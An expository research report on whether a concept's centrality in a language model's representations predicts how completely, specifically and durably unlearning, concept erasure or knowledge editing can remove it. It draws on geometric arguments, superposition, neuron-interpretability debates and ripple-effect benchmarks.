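# Does a concept's centrality in learned representations predict how cleanly it can be removed?

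## What do “central” and “cleanly removed” mean?

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in doing so it acquires facts, skills and habits of behaviour. Its developers sometimes want to remove one of these. For example, a person may ask them to delete her private details, or a government may worry that the model can help people build weapons. Existing removal techniques are known to leave the unwanted material in some form, damage other knowledge, or allow the material to return after further training.

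A developer might want to remove a minor fact from a model, such as the name of a private person's employer, or remove the model's ability to deceive. The fact seems connected to almost nothing else the model has learned, while deception seems connected to a great deal, since a competent liar has to keep track of what is true, what the listener believes and what the listener would do if they believed something else. A natural guess is that the fact would be easier to remove because it has fewer connections. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) start from a general form of this guess in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, which is that dense connections should make a memory harder to remove cleanly. "Connected" and "cleanly" each have several meanings in this research, so the guess can be judged true or false only after choosing a meaning for each.

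### Weights, activations and features

A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are numbers that it computes from the weights and each new piece of text. The model computes them in a series of layers, and every token (a word or part of one) has its own list of activations at each layer. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small models with 16 layers and 1,024 activations per token at each layer. Each of these lists is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions.

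A feature is a unit of meaning in the model's activations, such as that the text is about biology or that the speaker is joking. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. The direction may not match any single activation, so researchers look for features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the whole list of activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They can then draw graphs of which features influence which. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that such graphs are hypotheses about the computation and need to be tested by experiment.

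The main ways of interfering with a concept differ in which of these numbers they change. Erasure alters activations so that the concept can't be read from them. This guarantee is often limited and may hold only against a chosen class of classifiers, such as linear ones, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Ablation switches off a feature, neuron or direction so that the experimenter can see what changes. Steering turns a feature up or down while the model runs, without changing the weights. Knowledge editing changes the weights to replace the model's answer about a chosen fact, while unlearning changes them to leave the model with no answer.

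*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem. Both look for new weights that minimise the sum of three penalties: one for missing the desired answer where the model should change, one for changing its answers where it should not, and one for altering the weights too much. The desired answer is a new fact in editing, such as a different employer, and a blank, neutral answer in unlearning.

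This report uses "unlearning" for any change of weights that aims to make a model lose chosen knowledge, as many experiments on language models do. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data, and they class refusal training, suppression and editing as different things. Their complaint has merit, but a question that covers facts, skills and tendencies needs the wider sense.

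### Complete, specific and durable

A removal is complete if the target is gone however one looks for it, specific if it does little harm to anything else, and durable if the target does not return. A clean removal is all three. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, list much the same requirements in more detail: forgetting should carry over to other phrasings and resist attacks that try to extract training data, benign abilities should survive, and relearning should be difficult. (They add cost, which matters in practice but has nothing to do with cleanness.)

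A removal method can pass one test and fail the others. Suppose a model has learned that Marta Okell keeps the books at a bakery, and a developer trains it to reply that it does not know where she works. The training damages nothing else in the model, so the removal is specific. But the model still names her when asked who keeps the bakery's books, so the removal is not complete. When the developer later trains the model on recipes, the original answer returns, so the removal is not durable either. A more aggressive method might remove the fact permanently and under every phrasing but leave the model unable to say what a bookkeeper does, which would make the removal complete and durable but not specific.

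Real methods fail in similar ways. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about the people in them. The models still scored 98% or better at completing the biographies, so anyone who tested them only with questions would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a related dilemma in image generators. Some methods for removing "horse" stop the model from drawing a horse when asked for one, but it still draws one when the prompt mentions a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack. Other methods prevent this but make the model worse at drawing donkeys and zebras.

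The hard part of judging specificity is deciding how much harm to other knowledge is too much. The obvious standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the target. Triantafillou and colleagues use two quantities to describe how such a model should behave. The self-influence of a training example is how much training on it raises the model's chance of getting that example right. Its cross-influence is how much training on it raises the chance of getting some *other* example right. An example with high self-influence and low cross-influence can be removed without loss elsewhere. When both are high, even a perfect removal harms other predictions, because a model that had never seen the example would also do worse on them. Some of the damage around a central concept may therefore come from losing the concept itself rather than from the removal method.

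For deception, this standard of comparison may not exist. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which one can identify the training data responsible, and they exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, which may arise from many different examples. Lies appear in novels, histories, court reports and everyday conversation, so it is hard to say what training data would be left without them.

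### Ways to measure centrality

A concept's centrality is how widely it is connected to, or used in, the rest of a model's knowledge and behavior. Researchers have measured centrality, or something close to it, in at least six ways.

The most literal measure of centrality counts links in a graph of facts. Such a graph has a point for each person, company or thing and a link for each relation between two of them. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, stores facts in this form and measures the distance between points in hops. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) invented a set of companies and contracts for *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*. They scored each contract by adding up the links at its two ends and subtracting one, to avoid counting the contract itself twice. Company A has 8 contracts and company B has 7, so the contract between them scores 8 + 7 − 1 = 14. A's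 contract with company C, which has no other contracts, scores 8.

Shah and colleagues build a graph by linking any two names that occur together in a text. For the Harry Potter books, the graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links. They computed nine scores from it, which turned out to carry nearly the same information. The score they rely on counts how often a prompt mentions each entity, multiplies that count by 0.85 for every hop between the entity and the nearest major character, and adds up the results. A prompt that names more characters scores higher, so the score depends on the wording of a question as well as on the fact.

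Popularity in text is a different quantity. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other in a model's training text. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses counts of Wikipedia links and a language model's judgement of how salient a fact is. Wikipedia links also form a graph, so counting them partly measures connectedness as well as popularity.

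Luo and colleagues instead used a concept's breadth in a hierarchy to measure centrality. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort concepts into roots (broad, domain-level ideas), intermediate nodes (subtopics) and leaves (particular entities). A model's internal representations may not follow this hierarchy.

The remaining measures come from inside the model. One is activation overlap, the similarity between the internal states that two prompts produce. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares the activations for a fact's subject and relation with those for a neighbouring fact, both at the layer to be edited, by computing the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

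Overlap can also be measured between gradients, which give, for every weight, how much a small change in it would alter the probability of a certain answer. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) computes the cosine between the gradients of two facts, for example that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States and that he speaks English. A high cosine suggests that editing the weights to change one fact will also affect the model's answer about the other. Gradient overlap can differ from activation overlap because a gradient depends on the answer, while the activations for a subject and a relation do not. Both compare two facts at a time, so measuring a fact's centrality requires averaging its overlap with many others.

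Another way to measure a feature's centrality is to ablate it and count how many later features change. Two large counts of this kind come from models of cell biology, not language. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated 4,065 features one at a time, and each ablation changed between 0 and 2,138 features in three later layers, with an average of about 343. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a single early feature affected more than 8,000 later ones. This count is the closest measure to the everyday idea of centrality, something that much else depends on. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) ties difficulty to the length and depth of the pathway behind an answer, which is a different property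 because many other computations may not share a long pathway.

These measures can rank the same facts in opposite orders. The opening line of *Moby-Dick* must appear in training text constantly, yet hardly any other fact depends on it. It is famous and isolated. Among Qiu and colleagues' contracts the reverse can happen. Every contract comes with 20 questions, so the one between A and B is no more frequent in the data than the one between A and C, but it has far more links. (B's name does appear more often than C's, so even here popularity is not wholly under control.)

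### Entanglement, and the several things "deception" can mean

Entanglement is a relation between two bodies of knowledge, usually the one to forget and the one to keep, whereas centrality relates one concept to everything else. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as the degree to which the two bodies of knowledge share structure in the network. They distinguish it from localisation, which is where in the weights the knowledge is stored. To measure entanglement, they average the activations for each passage of text into a single vector, which can be treated as a point. They then compute how far the points for biology passages separate from those for unrelated passages.

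Zebras are hardly central to what an image generator has learned, but they are heavily entangled with horses. Overlap can even occur within a single concept. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tested unlearning on topics with both harmful and benign uses, such as encryption, and found that how well the two could be separated depended more on the topic and the model than on the method. *DUSK* (2026) used documents that share only some of their facts, and nine methods either lost shared facts or failed to remove all the target material. A central concept presumably overlaps with almost any knowledge worth keeping, not just with its neighbours as a peripheral concept does. Evidence about entanglement is therefore relevant to the question of centrality but doesn't settle it.

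For deception, we also need to distinguish between knowledge, ability and tendency. A model must know about deception to summarise *Othello*. The ability to deceive means being able to compose a falsehood that fits what the listener already believes, and the tendency means deceiving when nobody has asked for it. These can occur separately in people (an honest detective knows a lot about fraud) and may well do so in models. A developer who wants to remove the tendency may want to keep the knowledge, if only so that the model can recognise a scam. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge is typically localised while capabilities arise from many pieces working together, which would make the ability harder to remove than the knowledge.

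### A hypothesis that could be false

Suppose two concepts appeared equally often in a model's training data and the model learned them equally well. The same removal method is then applied to both until the model fails direct questions about each to the same degree. The hypothesis is that removing the concept with the higher score on a named measure of centrality will leave more traces under other forms of questioning, damage more of the model's other knowledge, or be reversed by less retraining. The hypothesis is false, for that measure and that test, if the two concepts show no difference or if the more central one is removed more cleanly. The second result is possible, since Shah and colleagues found that better-connected facts survived more often under one unlearning method and less often under another.

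Each condition in that statement is meant to rule out a confound. The most obvious confound is frequency, because people write more about things with many connections. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that frequent facts are harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. If so, central facts would be harder to unlearn even if their connections had no effect.

How well the model learned the item matters too. Before any unlearning, Shah and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between their graph score and recall. If recall of a central fact falls from 90% to 30%, and recall of a peripheral one falls from 40% to 20%, the model still recalls the central fact more often, even though its recall fell by more.

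The strength of the removal also matters, because stronger unlearning makes a model forget more but also causes more collateral damage. Qiu and colleagues held the strength constant by using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, for highly and weakly connected contracts. Wybitul and colleagues instead compare models at the same rise in error on the material to forget, measured from each model's own baseline. Their comparison is better for a claim about collateral damage, since a fact that is hard to remove could otherwise look harmless to remove merely because the method had barely affected it.

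Even with these factors controlled, two facts differ in many ways besides their connections. Wybitul and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the data and the method fixed and varying the model. They train several versions in which the same knowledge is entangled with the rest to different degrees. They acknowledge that changing the training may also change other properties of the model.

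## Why would overlapping representations make removal costly?

The idea that entangled concepts are harder to remove cleanly comes from geometry. If every concept had its own direction in a model's activations, at right angles to all the others, a developer could delete one direction without changing the rest. But if two directions are not at right angles, deleting one also removes part of the other. One can calculate how much from the angle between them.

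### Deleting one direction

The calculation below is original to this report and uses only elementary geometry. It measures centrality by activation overlap, the cosine between directions, and addresses only whether a removal is specific.

Let v be a unit vector along the concept to remove, and let u be a unit vector along a concept to keep. Deleting v means subtracting from every activation its component along v, which turns u into u − (u·v)v. If a later layer detects the kept concept by taking the dot product of the activations with u, its reading falls from u·u = 1 to 1 − (u·v)². The drop is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, because u·v is that cosine.

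At a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees, the kept concept loses 36% of its reading. At a cosine of 0.05, or about 87 degrees, it loses 0.25%. The loss is the square of the cosine, so a few close neighbours can matter more than many distant ones. The loss need not be permanent. At a cosine of 0.6, what remains of u is an arrow of length 0.8, and further training could adjust the later layer to detect and amplify it.

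Whether a concept with more neighbours does more damage when removed depends on how those neighbours relate to each other. Suppose that a hundred kept concepts all lie at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their cosines with the removed direction v add up to at most 1, because v has length 1. Deleting v therefore removes, on average, at most 1% of each concept's squared length. The loss may be spread evenly, with a cosine of 0.1 for each concept, or v may coincide with one concept and destroy it while leaving the other 99 intact. The maximum total loss would be the same for a thousand such concepts.

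Now give the hundred neighbours something in common. Let each one be 0.6v + 0.8wᵢ, where the w's lie at right angles to v and to one another. Every neighbour still has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but every one now has a cosine of 0.6 with v and loses 36%. The total loss is 36 times the limit for perpendicular neighbours, although the number of neighbours is the same. The difference between any two of them, 0.8wᵢ − 0.8wⱼ, contains no v and survives untouched. If v meant "French" and the neighbours were Paris, Lyon and 98 other places, the model could tell Paris from Lyon as well as ever, but it would have a weaker signal that either of them is in France. (A model retrained without "French" would show some of that loss too.)

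Both cases assume that the neighbours appear one at a time. If ten of the hundred perpendicular neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.1, are active in the same text, their components along v add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1. Deleting v then lowers each of the ten readings by 10%, instead of the 1% when only one is active. If all hundred are active, their sum is 10v, and deleting v leaves nothing. So a developer who wants to predict the damage needs to know how much of v the activations for other concepts contain, which can't be worked out from the number of v's links.

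### Erasing a concept from every linear reader

In practice, nobody knows v in advance. A developer has texts with and without the concept, along with the activations each text produces, and must use these to work out what to delete. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, solves a version of this problem. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier (one that only takes a weighted sum of the activations) can predict the concept better than a constant guess does.

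They proved that the guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every class, such as texts about women and texts about men. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual (convex) ways of scoring errors, a linear classifier can't do better on the real activations than it would if every text had the average activation for its class. If those averages are equal, every text would then have the same activation, and the classifier couldn't tell the classes apart.

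Many transformations make the class averages coincide, including the useless one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It centres the activations and "whitens" them, stretching and squeezing the space until they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that correlates with the concept's labels, undoes the stretching, and subtracts the result from the original activations. For a concept with two values, this moves every point parallel to the line that joins the two class averages. A perpendicular projection could move points in the same direction, but LEACE uses the correlations among all the activations to set how far each point moves, so the total movement is smaller.

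Even the smallest change that erases one concept can harm others. Suppose that most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, and that a developer erases gender so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. If a linear classifier could still pick out the nurses perfectly, its answers would also predict gender better than a constant guess. The erasure must therefore have weakened the signal for "nurse", and any algorithm with the same guarantee would have done so too. If a linear predictor could identify both concepts perfectly before the erasure, the share of the variation in "nurse" that the best linear predictor can no longer explain is the square of the correlation between the two labels. For a correlation of 0.6, that share is 36%.

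Pont and Garth (2026) measure this kind of harm in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They score a concept by how far a trained reader outperforms the best constant guess, erase a different concept with LEACE, retrain the reader, and record the relative fall in the score. If erasing gender lowered the score for "nurse" from 0.50 to 0.32, the interference would be 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. Averaging interference over many kept concepts would also measure the erased concept's centrality, and would be closer to the harm from removal than cosine similarity alone.

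Pont and Garth also tried to reduce the overlap before removing the concept. They transformed the activations to separate the unwanted concept from the information needed for a task, then applied existing erasure methods. Accuracy on the group that was classified least accurately was on average 21.89 points higher than with the erasure methods alone, while a comparable amount of the unwanted concept remained readable. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the overlap and the damage fell. It isn't decisive, because part of the gain may come from their procedure protecting the task information directly.

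### What a nonlinear reader can still find

The LEACE guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and a language model can use its activations nonlinearly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a simple example in which activations form four clusters, one at each corner of a square. The concept is present at two opposite corners and absent at the other two. Both classes average to the centre of the square, so the concept passes the test for linear erasure, and no straight line separates the classes. But a classifier that sorts the points into the four clusters can recover the concept, because each cluster belongs to one class.

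The four-way classifier in this example uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, as language models do when selecting tokens. Researchers had argued that a model's final layer could not recover a linearly erased concept because that layer is linear, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument fails because the softmax is nonlinear. (They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the output of a classifier with only two possible answers can't reveal the concept.) The removal may therefore be incomplete even at the model's last step, and earlier layers are far more capable of extracting information nonlinearly.

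A more thorough method would match the full distributions of the two classes' activations, not just their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, attempt this by searching for a projection that makes the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, and they find no number that is best in general. They describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

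The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how damage to other concepts can grow with the number of dimensions deleted. LEACE deletes one dimension for a concept with two values. If a developer deletes k perpendicular dimensions instead, the most that a set of perpendicular neighbours can lose in total rises from 1 to k. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, deleting 100 reduces the reading along a randomly chosen direction by about 10%. A concept that appears in many forms presumably occupies more dimensions than a single fact does, so removing it completely would do more damage to other concepts, even if none were especially close to it.

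### Changing the weights instead

Methods that edit weights have a related problem, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse for image generators in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. These models turn a prompt's words into vectors and multiply the vectors by weight matrices. An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, replaces one such matrix so that the vector for an unwanted concept, such as an artist's style, produces the output that a neutral concept used to produce. The vectors on a list of concepts to preserve should keep producing their original outputs. The new matrix minimises the total squared error across these requirements, and a formula gives it without training.

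An edit with low total error can still damage individual preserved concepts. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a single target, the output for a preserved concept changes by at least λ times as much as the output for the target, where λ depends on the overlap between the two concepts' vectors after a rescaling that takes into account all the vectors on the list. This is because the edit moves every output in the same direction, and the rescaled overlap determines how far each one moves.

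A small example shows how much the rescaling matters. Suppose two arrows of equal length lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, one for the target and one for a concept to preserve. Their cosine is 0.5, but the edit does no harm because some matrix changes the target's output as desired and leaves the other output unchanged. If we add another preserved arrow of the same length, 60 degrees from the target on its other side, the target becomes the sum of the two preserved arrows. No matrix can change the output for the sum while leaving the outputs for both parts unchanged, and the least-squares compromise moves each preserved output half as far as the target's. The cosines are no larger than before, but the edit now does damage because the target can be built entirely from concepts the developer wants to keep.

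Zhang and colleagues' own method allows only edits that leave the listed outputs exactly unchanged. To do this, it relies on the part of the target's vector that no combination of preserved vectors can reproduce. The smaller that part is, the more the weights must change. If it makes up half of the target's length, the weights must change twice as much as they would for a wholly distinct target, other things being equal, and if it makes up a tenth, ten times as much. The listed concepts are protected, but any concept the developer forgot to list is exposed to the larger change. In tests on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, a newer generator, the method preserved other concepts better than competing methods did.

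This is probably the clearest geometric reason to expect trouble when removing central concepts. A private person's employer has few related concepts, so a developer could list most of them, but nobody could list everything that draws on a concept like "what another person believes". However, the theorem covers only a single matrix in an image generator, while knowledge in a language model passes through many layers with nonlinear steps between them. The theorem is a reason to look for the effect in language models, but experiments are still needed to show whether it occurs there.

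### Superposition

The three arrows on the sheet of paper could not all be at right angles, because the paper has only two dimensions. Many researchers believe that language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they store more features than they have dimensions. Storing features this way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the idea prominent in 2022 with toy models, which are networks small enough to inspect completely. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten post for a general audience, describes one that had to store 400 features with only 30 neurons.

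The same post illustrates the principle with five concepts that share two neurons, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. When "dog" alone is active, its reading is 1, the two adjacent concepts read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. A later layer that ignores anything below 0.5 gets the right answer. But it gets the wrong answer when "dog" and "heart", which are not adjacent, are active together. Their directions add up to one that points at "apple", which lies between them, so "apple" reads 0.62 while "dog" and "heart" each read only 0.19.

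How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If "dog" and "heart" each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other, they occur together in one text in 10,000. Letting them overlap therefore causes only rare mistakes, and it allows the network to store three more concepts than it has neurons. Features that are often active together would cause frequent errors if they overlapped, so training should push them apart unless they have something in common that the network can use.

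If a developer deletes the "dog" direction, the two adjacent concepts lose about 10% of their readings and the other two lose about 65%, even in texts that don't mention dogs. The overlap did almost no harm in ordinary use, but after the deletion it badly damages concepts unrelated to dogs, which no graph of facts would predict.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage, though. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the squared cosine between two randomly chosen directions averages 1/1,024, so deleting one feature would remove about 0.1% of an unrelated feature's squared length on average. Larger models have more dimensions, so the loss is even smaller. Accidental overlap is therefore unlikely to explain severe damage to any particular concept in a large model. Components shared by related concepts, like the "French" in Paris and Lyon, are a much more likely cause.

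Crowding also makes it harder to tell what a feature is connected to. Researchers can calculate from a model's weights how strongly one feature would directly affect another if both were active. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that some of these connections may be by-products of squeezing many features through a limited number of dimensions, so two features that never interact can appear strongly linked. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A measure of centrality based on counting connections in the weights would include these too.

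### Are models less tangled than this?

Researchers disagree about how much unrelated material a real language model packs together. The debate, which intensified in late 2026, is mostly about neurons. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. If each neuron had only one function, a developer could switch off the right ones without affecting unrelated knowledge. The best-known evidence against neurons having only one function was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

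In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

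On this view, most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start with a single idea and extend to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

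If this holds for language models, switching off a neuron would mostly harm concepts related to the target and largely spare unrelated ones. The damage should also be greater in small models, where a single neuron has to cover more related concepts. Central concepts would therefore be harder to remove cleanly if "central" means having many closely related concepts. This matters less for a concept that is merely mentioned often.

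Other work supports part of this account. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

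A neuron can have more than one use even if it rarely serves two at once. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds only one concept each time, and this causes no problem for the model. But a developer who switched the neuron off to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

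Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So the model assembles the answer from parts instead of storing the fact separately, and those parts presumably help with other answers too. Readable neurons would let a developer see what a removal is likely to harm, but the parts would still be shared.

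Existing removal methods don't take advantage of this readability either. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Removal can evidently be incomplete even when a model's neurons are clean.

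Researchers also disagree about how sparse the computation is. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few "expert" blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

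The reply is a fair correction to the idea that only a handful of neurons matter at any moment, but it is weaker evidence about removal. Predicting one token takes grammar, style and topic as well as any particular fact, so the number of neurons used per token could rise even if each fact were still stored in as few neurons as before.

The two sides may also be describing different places in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-style compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not among MLP neurons, where it would cause too much noise. Erasure and steering usually act on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, a developer who deletes a direction there would encounter more accidental overlap than one who switches off neurons to remove the same concept.

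### The same angle can mean no damage or total damage

All the percentages so far depend on the assumption that later layers detect a kept concept by reading along its own direction, u, which may not be true. Suppose u = 0.6v + 0.8w, where v is again the direction to delete and w is perpendicular to it. If later layers read only the w part, the reading is 0.8 both before and after the deletion, so nothing is lost. If they read only the v part, the reading falls from 0.6 to zero. The loss can therefore be either 0% or 100% with the same cosine of 0.6 between u and v.

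How much a removal disrupts the model also depends on how many later computations use the affected features. Two features can make the same angle with the target while one feeds thousands of later features and the other feeds none. Ablation counts from models of cell biology vary about that widely. Angles between features within a layer don't determine this number, because it depends on the weights of later layers.

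Those later layers can also respond to one direction in several different ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Changing the strength completely changes the effect on behaviour, even though the vector's angle with every other feature stays the same. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards a task of their own but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt concludes that researchers should expect a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and should focus on testing the results.

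Gradients come somewhat closer to measuring how much a model uses a direction. For a small change to the activations, the effect on an answer is approximately the dot product of that change with the answer's gradient, which accounts for all the later layers. A direction can therefore have a large or small effect on the answer whether it lies close to a fact's direction or at a wide angle to it. But this estimate is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a whole direction often changes the activations a lot.

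## How does changing one fact disturb related facts?

Knowledge editing offers a way to test the geometric argument on language models, because an experimenter can change one fact and then check the model's answers about others. Suppose a developer edits a model so that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria instead of the United States. The model's answer about the currency used in his country of citizenship should then change to the Syrian pound, but its answer about his birthplace should stay the same. Researchers call changes to other answers ripple effects, whether they are wanted, like the change in currency, or unwanted, like a change in birthplace.

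An edit that misses implied facts is incomplete, and an edit that alters unrelated facts isn't specific.

### The RippleEdits test

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the most widely used test of ripple effects. It draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects. On average, each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions about facts no more than two hops away.

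The questions fall under six criteria, four of which test for wanted changes. The model should draw logical consequences (if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince should also be listed as that man's sibling). It should combine the new fact with existing facts about the new answer, as in the question about DiCaprio's currency, and with facts that identify the subject, for instance by giving the new citizenship of the male lead in *Titanic*. It should give the same answer when a question uses another form of the subject's name. The last two criteria test for unwanted changes. The subject's unrelated facts should stay the same, and when a question has several right answers, adding one should not delete the others.

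Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, the three editing methods they tested averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. In GPT-2, a small early model, between 34% and 39% of unrelated facts about the edited subject survived. Among 200 failures of the editing method ROME in each of three models, the model still gave the old answer in 20% to 27%. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, wrote something irrelevant or declined to answer.

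The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This in-context editing beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. So the model could often work out the consequences of a new fact, but changing the weights didn't make it do so. In-context editing doesn't help with removing a fact, though, because the old one is still in the weights.

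Edits may produce the wanted changes even less often than these scores suggest. *PropMEND* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports that the edit contains the exact answer to 31.9% of the questions about implied facts in its test set. A model can answer these correctly by repeating the new answer whenever the subject comes up.

Later editing methods have not solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* tests five of them on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the model also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, made the most wanted changes (68.2%) and lost the fewest facts (54.5%), so the two rates don't have to rise together.

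The same study sorted the edits by the activation overlap among the facts involved. The model lost more facts when they were close to the edited one. It also lost more when the facts to preserve were densely packed, without a comparable gain in intended changes. If the density of a fact's neighbourhood measures its centrality, this is some evidence that editing central facts is less specific. But the study did not manipulate density, so some other property of the dense neighbourhoods could explain the losses.

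### Which facts move together?

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* uses its measure of gradient overlap, called GradSim, to predict ripples before an edit:

GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

Here q₁ is a prompt such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", a₁ is the model's original answer, and P(a₁ | q₁) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights, and q₂ and a₂ are the prompt and answer for a related fact.

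Across several models, editors and ways of scoring, GradSim correlated with success on facts that should have changed, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. The data points fall into two clusters, which probably correspond to edits that worked and edits that didn't, so some of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. GradSim did not correlate significantly with success on facts that should have stayed the same. It therefore gives some indication of whether an edit will be complete, but there is little evidence that it predicts collateral damage.

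Gradients can also be similar for facts that should not change together. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. Models also answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks; the edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic".

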